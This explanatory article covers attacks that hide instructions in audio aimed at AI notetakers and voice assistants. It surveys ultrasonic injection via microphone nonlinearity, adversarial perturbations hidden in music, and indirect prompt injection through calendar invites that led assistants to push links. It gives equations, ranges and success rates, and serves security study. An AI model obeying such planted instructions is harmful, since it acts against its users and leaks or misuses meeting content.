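# Hidden audio instructions in background music and the security of AI meeting notetakers

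## What are AI meeting notetakers, and how can a sound become an instruction?

An AI notetaker is software, or a small device, that records a meeting, transcribes it and uses a language model to write a summary or a task list. Such tools have spread across Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, as PYMNTS reported in *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026), and Zoom's AI Companion can join meetings on competing platforms. Some notetakers appear in the participant list and others trigger a pop-up notice. A participant may also run a personal device that nobody else knows about, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026). In *#38* (2026), the technology journalist Ivan Mehta tested a notetaker worn as a ring, which bystanders could take for jewellery or a fitness tracker. Mehta also lists desktop products, including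 Granola and Fireflies, that can record a call without adding a visible bot.

A notetaker takes in all the sound that reaches it, including sound that nobody in the meeting spoke. In May 2026, the news site Cybernews described one way to abuse this in *AI voice bots hijacked by 'hidden' sounds in podcasts, MP3 files*. In the scenario, which Cybernews called theoretical, an employee joins a Zoom call where soft music plays under a presentation. The music carries a malicious instruction for an AI tool on the call, but it sounds normal, with "maybe just a little more of an echo than usual", as quoted in Feedbagel's *Hidden audio signals can hijack AI voice assistants into performing unauthorized actions*.

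The story is based on real research by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* presented AudioHijack, a method that made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure carry out actions their users had not requested. ThreatCluster's *New Audio Hijacking Technique Threatens AI Voice Assistants* dates the Cybernews report to 24 May, and Edd Gent covered the same work for IEEE Spectrum in an article listed in PulseAugur's *Hidden audio attacks compromise AI voice systems*. Chen and colleagues say an attacker could use the method in online meetings, and give Zoom AI Companion and ChatGPT's record mode as examples, but they tested neither. The nearest experiment came in October, when Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, showed that a doctored sound could corrupt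 a transcript and that the error then carried through into AI note-taking software. Their sound was a burst of about one second that resembled everyday noise, not music, so an attack through doctored background music on a call remains a hypothesis.

### From the meeting to the summary

Where a notetaker gets its audio depends on the product. Zoom's My Notes feature uses both common arrangements, which the company describes in *Diagrams and Data Flows*. In a Zoom meeting, every participant's sound goes to a server called the Multimedia Router. My Notes takes the shared stream from there and does not capture anything else playing on the user's computer. Outside Zoom meetings, My Notes records the user's microphone and, where applicable, the system audio, meaning whatever the computer is playing. OpenAI's equivalent for the Mac also needs access to both, according to *ChatGPT Record*.

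How a notetaker receives audio matters for doctored music. A track that a remote participant shares from a computer arrives as a digital stream and may never pass through a loudspeaker or microphone. A track played in a conference room must first travel through the air to a microphone. A recorder in someone's pocket picks up only sound that travels through the air.

The sound then reaches the call software, which is designed for conversation. By default, Zoom and similar platforms filter out sounds that don't resemble speech, so music tends to fade or drop out, as Rutgers' *Zoom for Music* warns musicians. The sender can turn these filters off in the settings, which the guide is meant to help musicians do.

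A speech-to-text program then turns the remaining audio into written words. Zoom uses this text for live captions, the transcript and its AI features. If the host also records the meeting, Zoom transcribes the finished recording separately, and the result may differ from the live text. The same passage of music can therefore go through speech recognition twice, and either pass could transcribe it as words.

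The language model works from the transcript. According to Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy*, the Meeting Summary feature uses the meeting transcript and, if the account allows it, chat messages and any text that software can read off a shared screen. Models from Zoom, OpenAI or Anthropic turn this into a summary with next steps. Customers can have Zoom delete the transcript as soon as the summary exists. This protects privacy, but then nobody can check the transcript to find where an odd line in the summary came from.

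The last step is distribution, which often happens before anyone has read the result. Zoom can share summaries by email and in its Team Chat. Fortune (2024) reported that Alex Bilzerian, a researcher and engineer, met a venture-capital firm on Zoom while the notetaker Otter recorded. Otter afterwards emailed him a transcript that included hours of the firm's private conversation after the meeting. This happened because of a default setting, without any attacker. Other AI features can also use the notes as source material. ZoomMate, an assistant that can draw on summaries and My Notes, can create or update records in connected business systems such as Jira and HubSpot, so an error in a summary could lead to an action in those systems.

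### Transcript first, or sound straight into the model

The route just described is a two-stage pipeline in which a speech-to-text system writes a transcript and a separate language model works from it. An audio-language model instead takes sound itself as input, without a transcript. Chen and colleagues explain the newer design by noting that passing everything through text adds delay and discards acoustic information, such as tone of voice or background sounds.

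To influence a two-stage notetaker, a hidden signal must come out of the speech-to-text system as words or distort the transcription of what others say. The resulting words remain in the transcript, where a careful reader could find them. A signal can influence an audio-language model without corresponding to any words, because it only has to push the model's internal processing towards the output the attacker wants. In that case, there may be no written trace of the input.

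The best-known notetakers use the two-stage design, according to their vendors' documents. Zoom sends meeting audio to speech recognition and gives its AI the resulting text. OpenAI uses the audio from ChatGPT Record only for transcription, deletes it afterwards, and generates the notes after the transcript is uploaded. For the audio recap in Teams, users must turn on transcription, and a GPT model then generates the recap, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about meeting audio recap*. Chen and colleagues, however, present Zoom AI Companion and ChatGPT's record mode as settings where an audio-language model takes in the participants' sound. If the vendors' descriptions are accurate, an attack built for audio-language models would not work on either product without changes. The products that Chen and colleagues hijacked were voice agents, which people talk to directly.

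The term "speech recognition" does not specify what kind of model does the recognising. Many systems are specialised networks trained only to turn sound into text. But Liu and colleagues describe a newer type in which a speech encoder, the part that converts sound into numbers, feeds a general-purpose language model that writes the transcript. They report that developers increasingly use such systems as the front end of note-taking agents and meeting summarisers. A notetaker of this kind can still be described as having two stages, but the first contains an audio-language model. Zoom's and OpenAI's descriptions do not make clear whether their transcription works this way.

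### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model is asked to process, so that it follows them instead of its user. Chen and colleagues distinguish two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and controls everything the model receives. The typical case is a jailbreak, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is present but innocent, and the attacker is a third party who can alter only the data, such as a web page, an email or a piece of music.

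Indirect injection is harder to carry out than direct injection. The attacker does not know what the user will ask for, so the planted instruction has to work with any request, and the user must not notice it. An instruction hidden in a meeting's background music would be an example.

Researchers have shown that indirect injection through ordinary text works on widely used products. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), they hid instructions in a meeting title and sent the invitation to a user's Google Calendar. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, it read offensive content aloud. In another version, the instructions took effect only after the user thanked the assistant, which then recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and supplied a link. The security firm SafeBreach found a similar weakness in Gemini on Android: crafted notifications from WhatsApp,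 Slack or text messages could steer the voice assistant. Google has since patched it, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026).

A language model can act on an instruction hidden in a calendar title because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the material to be processed as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text or sound. A conventional database can store a customer's name in a field that it will never run as a command, whatever the name contains, but a language model has no such field. Developers can mark where the data begins and train the model to give less weight to instructions found there. This training only creates a tendency, however, and the model's design does not prevent it from obeying instructions in any part of the sequence.

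Meetings are full of genuine instructions, which makes it harder to separate speech the notetaker should record from commands it should follow. When a manager asks for the budget to go to the finance team by Friday, the notetaker should add that to the task list. If it ignored every command in the transcript, it would miss such tasks and be of little use. It has to record the order without carrying it out, and an attacker's sentence may look much like the manager's.

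The markings that separate instructions from other material are weaker in audio than in text. Text software can at least keep the user's typed request apart from an attached document. In a voice conversation, Chen and colleagues point out, a single audio stream may contain the user's spoken instruction, the material to be analysed, or both.

### Frequency, sampling rate and decibels

Frequency, one of three measures of sound that recur in the experiments, is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz) and heard as pitch. Young people with good hearing perceive sounds from about 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz (20 kHz), and the upper limit falls with age. Most of what makes speech intelligible lies below 8 kHz. Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz. Near-ultrasound, at about 17 to 22 kHz, is inaudible to many adults but audible to some teenagers.

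A computer stores sound as a series of measurements, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. Music files commonly use 44,100 samples per second, so they can represent frequencies below 22.05 kHz. Many speech-to-text systems use 16,000 samples per second, so their input cannot contain frequencies above 8 kHz. A 25 kHz tone can therefore affect such a system only if it first turns into a sound below 8 kHz.

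This can happen through aliasing. If no filter removes a high frequency before sampling, it appears in the recording as a false, lower one. For example, a 30 kHz tone sampled 48,000 times per second (48 kHz) appears at 18 kHz, the difference between the two. Recording equipment normally includes a filter to prevent this.

Decibels (dB) express the ratio between two sound levels on a logarithmic scale. For two sounds with amplitudes A₁ and A₂, the difference is 20 × log₁₀(A₁/A₂), so doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB. A room's sound level, such as 60 dB for roughly the level of conversation, is measured relative to a fixed reference close to the faintest sound a person can hear. Attack papers more often compare the hidden signal with the host audio, which is the music, speech or noise that conceals it. A signal 20 dB below the music has a tenth of its amplitude, and one 40 dB below has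 a hundredth.

### Three meanings of "inaudible"

News reports use "inaudible" for attacks that have little in common physically, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

Strictly speaking, an inaudible sound is one outside the range of human hearing. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes an attack at the edge of that range. The attack sends near-ultrasound to a phone or similar device, where slight distortion in the microphone turns it into a signal at speech frequencies. People nearby hear little or nothing, but the recording contains words. The attack needs a physical microphone for this conversion.

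Other signals are well within the range of hearing but are hidden, usually by masking, in which a louder sound stops a listener from hearing a quieter one close to it in pitch or time. Dorothea Kolossa, quoted by the Horst Görtz Institute at Ruhr University Bochum, explains that while the ear is processing a loud sound at one frequency, it misses quieter sounds at that frequency for a few milliseconds. The MP3 format saves space by leaving out sounds that listeners would miss. The Bochum researchers used the same effect to hide commands for Kaldi, a speech-to-text system. People heard the original recording with, at most, some faint noise.

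AudioHijack also works within the range of hearing, but it disguises its changes as reverberation, the natural echo of a room. ThreatCluster's phrase "inaudible audio signals" is misleading, because a listener may well hear the added echo, as the Cybernews scenario allows, but have no reason to suspect it. A filter that removes ultrasound would not affect such a signal.

In the loosest sense of "hidden", people hear the sound but don't recognize it as a message. Liu and colleagues shaped their one-second bursts to resemble notification tones, car horns and the hum of ventilation. The signal can then be as loud as a real notification tone, which helps it reach the microphone intact. They suggest that an attacker could play such a sound at intervals from a nearby loudspeaker, or embed it in the soundtrack of ordinary media.

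## How can ultrasound put words into a recording?

In these attacks, the attacker puts a recorded voice onto an ultrasonic tone, which is too high for people to hear. Ultrasound can affect a speech-to-text system only after it is shifted down into the speech range. The target's own microphone and its amplifier do this, recreating the voice as an electrical signal even though it was never audible in the air.

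### How an inaudible tone carries a voice

The first step is amplitude modulation, the technique behind AM radio. The sender takes a steady high-frequency tone, the carrier wave, and varies its strength in step with a speech signal. If v(t) is the speech signal at time t and f is the frequency of the carrier wave, the transmitted sound is

s(t) = [1 + v(t)] × cos(2πft)

Suppose the "speech" is a single 1 kHz tone and the carrier wave is at 25 kHz. The result is a 25 kHz tone that swells and fades a thousand times per second. This is the same as three steady tones played together: the carrier at 25 kHz and two weaker tones, called sidebands, at 24 and 26 kHz. All three are too high for humans to hear, and the air contains no 1 kHz sound.

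A perfect microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound pressure, so these three tones would come out as the same three tones. Real microphones and amplifiers deviate a little from this, and engineers describe the deviation with a series:

output = k₁·s + k₂·s² + k₃·s³ + …

The first term is ordinary amplification. The numbers k₂, k₃ and so on are small and describe the distortion, which engineers call microphone nonlinearity. The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the input, an effect that is slight at ordinary sound levels but large with loud ultrasound. Two tones that pass through a squared term produce new tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies and at twice each frequency, as *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) explains. That paper uses the effect to protect against eavesdropping by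 injecting noise into the eavesdropper's microphone.

In the example, neighbouring tones are 1 kHz apart and the two outer ones are 2 kHz apart, so squaring creates components at 1 kHz and 2 kHz. The 1 kHz component is the original signal, and the 2 kHz component is distortion with a quarter of the signal's amplitude, or about 12 dB less.

| Part of the microphone's output | Frequencies | After the recorder's low-pass filter |
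|---|---|---|
| k₁·s | 24, 25 and 26 kHz | Gone |
| k₂·s², differences | 1 and 2 kHz | Still there |
| k₂·s², sums and doubles | 48 to 52 kHz | Gone |

Speech contains many frequencies at once, but the calculation is the same. *SurfingAttack* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the low-frequency part of the output as k₂/2 × (1 + 2v + v²). The 2v term is a clean copy of the voice. The v² term mixes every frequency in the voice with every other, which makes the copy sound rough. A speech-to-text system can transcribe the result as long as the clean copy dominates.

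### Why a filter after the microphone comes too late

Recorders filter out ultrasound, but too late to stop this attack. In a typical device, sound passes through the microphone, one or more amplifiers, a low-pass filter that removes frequencies above about 20 kHz, and a converter that samples the signal. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the distortion happens in the microphone and amplifiers. By the time the signal reaches the filter, the 1 kHz component is already an ordinary audible-frequency signal, so the filter lets it through. The filter then removes the ultrasound that produced it, which is also the most obvious evidence of the attack.

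The filter prevents aliasing because it acts before the signal is sampled. To stop an attack through nonlinearity, a filter would have to block the ultrasound before it reaches the microphone.

Zhang and colleagues checked that real microphones behave as the equation predicts. They modulated a 2 kHz tone onto a 20 kHz carrier wave and played it to a miniature silicon microphone, the most common type in phones, and to an older type taken from a headset. A 2 kHz signal appeared in the output of both. They then played a computer-generated voice saying "Hey" to a phone, once as normal sound and once by ultrasound, and compared each recording with the original. On a scale where 0 means identical and values under 8 are usually good enough for speech recognition, the normal recording scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6, just under that limit.

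The squared term also limited the attack's range from the start. If the ultrasound reaching the microphone is half as strong, the recovered voice is a quarter as strong. Sound spreading freely through air loses about half its amplitude each time the distance doubles, so an ordinary voice drops by about 6 dB per doubling. A voice recovered from ultrasound drops by about 12 dB, even before the air absorbs some of the ultrasound. An attacker therefore has to be close to the microphone or play the signal very loudly.

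### DolphinAttack: voice assistants at close range

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of voice-controlled device, including phones, laptops, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. They mainly used a laboratory signal generator, an amplifier and a specialised ultrasonic loudspeaker, which produced 125 dB at 10 cm. They also built a portable version from a phone and extra parts costing less than $3. The background noise in their laboratory was about 55 dB. They counted a command as successful only if the device transcribed every word correctly.

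Silent commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and changed the navigation in the Audi. The range depended heavily on the hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from up to 175 cm away and the Echo from up to 165 cm. The other phones that accepted commands did so only when the loudspeaker was within 37 cm, and the iPhone 6s only within 4 cm. The iPhone 6 Plus did not accept commands, although its assistant woke up when the loudspeaker was 2 cm away.

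Waking the assistant was a separate obstacle, because Siri is trained to respond to its owner's voice. The researchers tried 89 synthetic voices, and 35 of them woke a Siri trained on a different voice. An AI notetaker has no such protection while recording, because it transcribes whoever speaks. In that respect it would be an easier target than the assistants in these experiments, though none of the studies attacked a notetaker.

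Song and Mittal were working on the same idea at Princeton. Their *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports that an Android phone carried out every command from 3 metres away and an Amazon Echo carried out 80% from 2 metres. Later researchers split the signal across an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers and reached 7.6 metres with 6 watts of power, according to the survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). Raising the power can make some of the hidden voice audible in the room, because air and loudspeakers are also slightly nonlinear and can distort the signal before it reaches the microphone. The survey lists this as an open problem for extending the range.

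### SurfingAttack: through the table

Yan and colleagues sent ultrasound through a tabletop instead of the air, using a $5 vibrating disc attached to the underside to reach phones lying on top. To confirm that the signal took this route, they blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. This stopped an airborne attack that had worked before, but the attack through the table still succeeded.

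The method worked on 15 of 17 phone models, failing only on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. To find out why, the researchers installed the same operating system on the Samsung and on a phone they had attacked successfully. The attack still failed on the Samsung, so they attributed the difference to the structure and materials of its body. The range also depended on the table's material. On a strip of aluminium 30 feet (about 9 metres) long, using 1.5 watts of power, a phone at the far end carried out every command. On fibreboard the range was only about half a metre, and on a plastic tabletop the attack failed.

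Noise in the room made little difference, because the signal travelled through the table. With recorded restaurant or airport noise of 75 to 85 dB, a Google Pixel still woke up every time and carried out the command in 16 of 20 attempts. When volunteers talked near the phone at more than 80 dB, it recognised at least 90% of the commands.

Two of the tests are closer to a notetaker's situation than an ordinary voice command is. In one, the researchers recorded the ultrasonic wake phrase on the target phone and later played the recording to its assistant. This worked on all 15 vulnerable phones, so the hidden words survived in an ordinary recording well enough for a speech-to-text system to recognise them. In the other, they silently dictated a text message while people talked nearby. If the conversation was louder than 65 dB, measured 5 cm from the phone, the phone almost always added some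 of it to the end of the message. A sentence planted during a meeting could run into the participants' words in the same way, which might spoil the instruction or make it look like part of the discussion.

Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table to pick up the assistant's replies. They first told the phone to lower its volume, then had it read out a text message containing a security code. Five volunteers in the researchers' laboratory, who sat near their phones without looking at the screens, noticed nothing. Such a small test tells us little about how often other people would notice.

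In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the signal for distance and for the distortion caused by the solid it travels through, and woke the assistants of six smartphones in more than 89.8% of attempts. All of these attacks through solids require someone to plant a device in the room, so using them against a meeting would take an intruder or an insider. They do not involve doctored background music.

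### NUIT: ordinary loudspeakers

Most people who could slip a sound into a meeting don't have ultrasonic equipment. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) showed in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* that an attacker could instead use the loudspeakers of phones, laptops, televisions and cars. The signal could then arrive in a video, an app or a web page, so the attacker wouldn't need to be near the target.

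Ordinary loudspeakers commonly produce nothing above about 22 kHz, and Xia and colleagues treated 16 kHz as the upper limit of most people's hearing. That leaves a band only 6 kHz wide. Normal amplitude modulation creates a sideband on each side of the carrier wave, so a voice spanning 6 kHz would take up 12 kHz. The researchers transmitted only one sideband, a method radio engineers have long used to save space. In the earlier example, this would leave the tones at 25 and 26 kHz, whose difference is still 1 kHz. It also reduces the distortion, because the unwanted 2 kHz component disappears without the tone at 24 kHz.

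Xia and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In the first, a device's loudspeaker played the command to its own microphone. Assistants mute or lower their loudspeaker shortly after the wake word, so the whole command had to fit into 0.77 seconds. In the second, one device played the command to another, which removed this limit. The second version succeeded against every model in their main comparison except the iPhone 6 Plus, the phone that had also resisted DolphinAttack.

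The researchers traced the iPhone 6 Plus's resistance to its amplifier. Its microphone circuit remained linear up to 115 dB, while the iPhone X's began to distort at 73 dB. Using such an amplifier in every device would be a poor defence, because it makes the phone worse at detecting soft speech. When the researchers played a soft voice from 50 cm away, the iPhone X woke up every time and the iPhone 6 Plus in only 10% of attempts.

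The maximum distance again depended on which devices were used. A MacBook Pro's loudspeaker could attack with at least 80% success from up to 9 cm against an iPhone XR, 20 cm against a Google Pixel 3, and 310 cm against a Dell laptop. A Samsung television reached 35 cm against the iPhone and 460 cm against an LG phone. The LG phone did not work as a source because its loudspeaker was too weak above 16 kHz. In simulated café noise of 70 dB, with the two devices 25 cm apart, the wake word worked in 80% of attempts and the following command in 40%.

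Loud host audio can block the hidden signal, a result that matters more for doctored music. Xia and colleagues mixed their signal with increasingly loud white noise. At the loudest setting, the attack from a device on itself never worked, and the attack from one device on another completed its command in only 30% of attempts. They attribute the first failure to automatic gain control, a circuit that lowers the microphone's sensitivity when the sound is loud and so weakens the hidden signal too. They therefore placed their signals in silent passages, such as pauses in speech or the gap after a song. Music that plays continuously under a presentation would leave few such gaps.

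The file format could also block the attack. Siri's wake phrase needs more bandwidth than those of its competitors, and MP3 and WMA removed too much of the high-frequency signal for the attack on Siri to work. Attacks on Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana still worked in those formats, and attacks on Siri worked in AAC.

### Did NUIT work through a video call?

The researchers believe the attack can work over video calls, but their published experiments include no success rates for calls. In UTSA's *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*, Guenevere Chen, one of the three researchers, says the attack "can even happen in Zooms during meetings". An unmuted participant could send the signal over the call, and another participant's computer would play it to a nearby phone. The team has posted videos of what it describes as real-time attacks during Zoom meetings,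 but these show at most that the attack worked on those occasions. Whether it would work on a typical call depends on the settings, because call software may remove the signal's high frequencies.

Even if it does work, Chen's example targets a voice assistant on a nearby phone. If someone shared a near-ultrasound track as digital audio with a notetaker that receives its audio directly from the call, no microphone would convert the track to lower frequencies. It would stay above 16 kHz, beyond what many speech-to-text systems take in.

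The signal could still enter through a microphone at the other end of the call. If someone played it in a conference room, the room's microphone could turn it into speech, which the call software would transmit like any other voice. Remote participants would hear the words through their loudspeakers, as would anyone who replayed the recording, so the attack is silent only for people in the room with the microphone. It is best suited to in-person meetings recorded by a phone or wearable notetaker, where nobody listens to the recording live and perhaps nobody plays it afterwards.

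### Sirens' Whisper: whole passages of speech

The early attacks delivered short commands such as "open the door". An instruction to a language model may need several sentences, which makes the roughness of the recovered voice a bigger problem. In *Sirens' Whisper*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, researchers from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and Microsoft set out to transmit longer passages accurately with consumer equipment.

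Their main improvement was to correct for distortion in advance. Above 17 kHz, loudspeakers, rooms and microphones weaken some frequencies more than others. The researchers measured this effect across several devices and environments, averaged the results, and shaped the signal to roughly offset the expected losses. They did not need access to the model that would process the recording.

In the standard set-up, a HiVi loudspeaker played the signal to an iPhone 14 Pro one metre away, and a commercial speech-to-text service transcribed the recovered speech. The researchers then played office, park, restaurant and street noise from a second loudspeaker, at 50 and 60 dB. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original, ranged from 2.1% to 4.3%. The highest rate came from office noise at 60 dB, but for the other three kinds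 of noise the rate was slightly lower at 60 dB than at 50 dB.

*Sirens' Whisper* measures the effect of distance less directly, by how often a language model answered the transmitted request instead of refusing it. This share fell from 78% at 1 metre to 76% at 4 metres, and was 70% with the loudspeaker at a right angle to the microphone. A model can refuse for reasons other than bad sound, so these percentages do not measure how many words came through. However, the small drop over distance suggests that the speech was still intelligible at 4 metres, which is enough to cross many meeting rooms.

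The researchers also compared three recording devices. The model answered 78% of the requests recorded on the iPhone and on a Hikvision microphone, and 68% of those recorded on a Redmi Note 12 phone. As in the worked example, the iPhone and the Hikvision microphone filtered out the near-ultrasound before saving the recording, which limits what a detector could later find in the file.

These results are much better than those the 2017 experiments achieved with laboratory equipment, but the test conditions still differed from a meeting. The noise came from recordings at a moderate level, and only one of the four, the restaurant recording, consisted of conversation. In a real meeting, someone may be speaking much closer to the microphone than the loudspeaker playing the hidden signal is. If two voices overlap, the transcript may contain the louder one or a mixture of both.

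In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that listen continuously, using ten ways of adding a hidden instruction while the user was talking, including the ultrasonic method from DolphinAttack. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted instruction in 69.1% of cases on average across the attacks. That average includes audible methods such as whispering, speeding up speech or using a foreign language, so it does not show how well ultrasound works while someone is talking.

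### Could people hear it?

*Sirens' Whisper* tested this with 32 people aged 21 to 63. Each person heard two versions of a background recording, one with the hidden signal and one without. They then heard a third sample and had to say which of the two it matched, which is called an ABX test. Someone who hears no difference has to guess and will be right half the time.

The backgrounds were played at about 70 dB. Average accuracy was 52.1% for a quiet setting, 47.5% for an office, 48.3% for a restaurant, 52.5% for a park and 49.2% for a street. None differs significantly from 50%.

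A result like this cannot prove that nobody heard the signal. The published p-values are consistent with 192 answers per background, or six per person. With that many answers, average accuracy would have to reach about 58% to be statistically significant. If three of the 32 people heard the signal perfectly and the other 29 guessed, the expected average would be about 55%, and the test would probably have missed them. It would take about five such listeners to raise the average to 58%.

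Stronger evidence comes from the participants' ratings of how different the two versions sounded, from 1 for "clearly different" to 5 for "indistinguishable". In the quiet setting, the mean was 4.995. If one person had consistently answered "clearly different", it would have been about 4.88, so probably none of the 32 participants plainly heard the signal in that setting. The lowest mean was 4.92, for the street.

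The same may not be true of other people, especially younger ones. *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2021) tested the hearing of 162 healthy adults through headphones. The table gives the percentage of ears that responded to each frequency.

| Age | 16 kHz | 18 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100% | 78.3% | 52.2% |
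| 31–40 | 64.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 41–50 | 38.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 51–60 | 30.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 61–70 | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |

*Sirens' Whisper* used frequencies between 17 and 22 kHz. Most people over 40 cannot hear much of that range, so their failure to notice the signal is weak evidence that it was well hidden. The useful evidence comes from participants in their twenties, but the age range of 21 to 63 does not show how many there were. If there were only five or six, the group was too small to show much about a meeting full of young employees. The test included no teenagers, so it cannot show whether they would hear the signal. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them, and Xia and colleagues concede that some young people may hear their signal.

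However, Wang and colleagues' figures probably overstate the risk that people would hear the signal. Wang and colleagues excluded smokers and people who had been exposed to loud noise, so their participants had better hearing than average. Someone who can detect a pure tone through headphones also may not notice a faint one from a loudspeaker while other sounds are playing. And the people in the ABX test were listening for a difference, which people in a meeting would have no reason to do. Most adults over 40 probably would not notice the signal in a meeting, but it is uncertain whether a room of people in their twenties would.

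## How can music hide words that only a machine picks up?

An attacker can also put words into music without ultrasound, by altering the music at frequencies people can hear until a speech-to-text system transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose, while listeners still hear music. The signal does not depend on microphone distortion, so it can also reach the software as a digital file.

### The search for a small change

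The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change that makes a model give the output an attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, expressed the search for it as a mathematical problem. A recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 for every second of sound in the system they attacked. Let x be the host audio, δ the change and t the target sentence, and let C(x) stand for the transcript that the system writes for x. The attacker wants to

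minimise dBₓ(δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

The first part is the peak level of the change relative to that of the host audio, in decibels. It is negative when the change is quieter. The second part requires the system to transcribe the target sentence letter for letter.

This version is hard to solve, because a transcript either matches or doesn't, and a failed attempt gives no clue about what to try next. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the requirement with a score:

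minimise |δ|² + c × ℓ(x + δ, t)

Here |δ|² is the energy of the change, which is small if the change is quiet. The loss, ℓ, falls as the system assigns a higher probability to the target sentence. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to quietness.

This is a white-box attack because it requires access to the model's internal parameters. Software uses them to calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the recording would make the target sentence more probable. It adjusts all the numbers a little, recalculates, and repeats this many times. Developers train a network in much the same way, except that they adjust the parameters instead of the recordings.

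A five-second clip gives the attacker 80,000 numbers to adjust, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attribute the weakness to blind spots. A network has so many parameters that training leaves its behaviour poorly defined for some inputs, and the attacker's search finds those inputs.

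### From noise to songs

The earliest commands of this kind were not embedded in music or any other recording. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, reduced a spoken command to the acoustic features that speech-to-text systems commonly use, then turned those features back into sound, which removed much of what people rely on to understand speech. They played the results at 88 dB to two phones about 3 metres away in a conference room, against background noise of 73 dB. The phones recognised the disguised "OK Google" in 95% of attempts, and people transcribed it correctly 22% of the time. The attack worked much less well with "Call 911", which the phones recognised in 40% of attempts and people understood 94% of the time. Even when the words were unintelligible, anyone in the room would have heard a loud, strange noise.

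Carlini and Wagner instead altered existing recordings. They took 100 speech clips, chose ten false transcripts for each, and got the open-source speech recognizer DeepSpeech to produce every one. On average, the sound they added peaked 31 dB below the recording's peak, or at about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, but the added sound had to be louder, at about a tenth of the music's amplitude. Music probably needs more alteration because it contains no speech sounds for the attacker to reuse.

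These attacks worked only as digital files. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker destroyed the hidden sentence, and so did adding faint random noise. A colleague talking over the music would alter the input far more than faint noise does. Carlini and Wagner could make the sentence survive noise by making the change to the audio about 10 dB louder, and survive MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder. If music needed the same increase, a change that survived MP3 compression would have more than half the amplitude of the music.

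In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in songs that worked when played through the air. They embedded 12 commands in 26 songs, producing more than 200 doctored versions, and attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source speech-to-text toolkit. When the songs were given to Kaldi directly as files, the attack succeeded every time, with changes of roughly 12% to 20% of the song's amplitude. For the test through the air, the researchers allowed for loudspeaker and background noise when searching for the changes to make to each song. They then played the songs in a meeting room, 1.5 metres from an iPhone, and passed the phone's recording to Kaldi.

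Kaldi got between 60% and 96% of the words right, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. Counting words is a generous measure, because a twelve-word command to dial a number scores 92% even if one digit is wrong. The songs played through loudspeakers also had to be altered far more than the files, by more than 80% of the song's amplitude.

None of the 204 people in the listening survey could make out a hidden word. Between 15% and 28% of listeners, depending on the genre, noticed something abnormal in the songs made to work as files, and 65% did in the songs made to work when played through the air. However, 40% of listeners attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or something like a radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song. People in a meeting might well dismiss such noise too, since they are used to poor sound.

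Yuan and colleagues think that fragments of the song combine with the changes made to it to form the sounds that the software recognises. When they hid a command in silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the spoken command. When they subtracted the original song from the doctored one and tested the remainder alone, it did not work as a command. A listener who isolated the alteration would therefore not necessarily hear speech in it.

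### Below the masking threshold

Limiting the overall loudness of a change is a crude way to hide it, because a faint hiss is obvious in a pause and inaudible under a loud chord. Masking gives a better limit. For each short stretch of host audio and each frequency, software can estimate a masking threshold, the level below which the louder sounds nearby will cover an added one. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built this into the objective, which in simplified form is

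minimise ℓ(x + δ, t) + α × (the amount by which δ exceeds θₓ)

The loss ℓ again measures how far the system is from writing the target sentence. θₓ is the masking threshold of the host audio, and α sets how heavily the search penalises any part of the change that rises above it. The change can be strong wherever the music is loud enough to cover it.

Schönherr and colleagues in Bochum, who took their model of hearing from the MP3 format, had already used masking against Kaldi. Given enough computation, they hid a randomly chosen sentence in speech in 98 of 100 attempts when they let the change exceed the threshold. They succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts with music and a strict limit on the change. All of these attempts used digital files.

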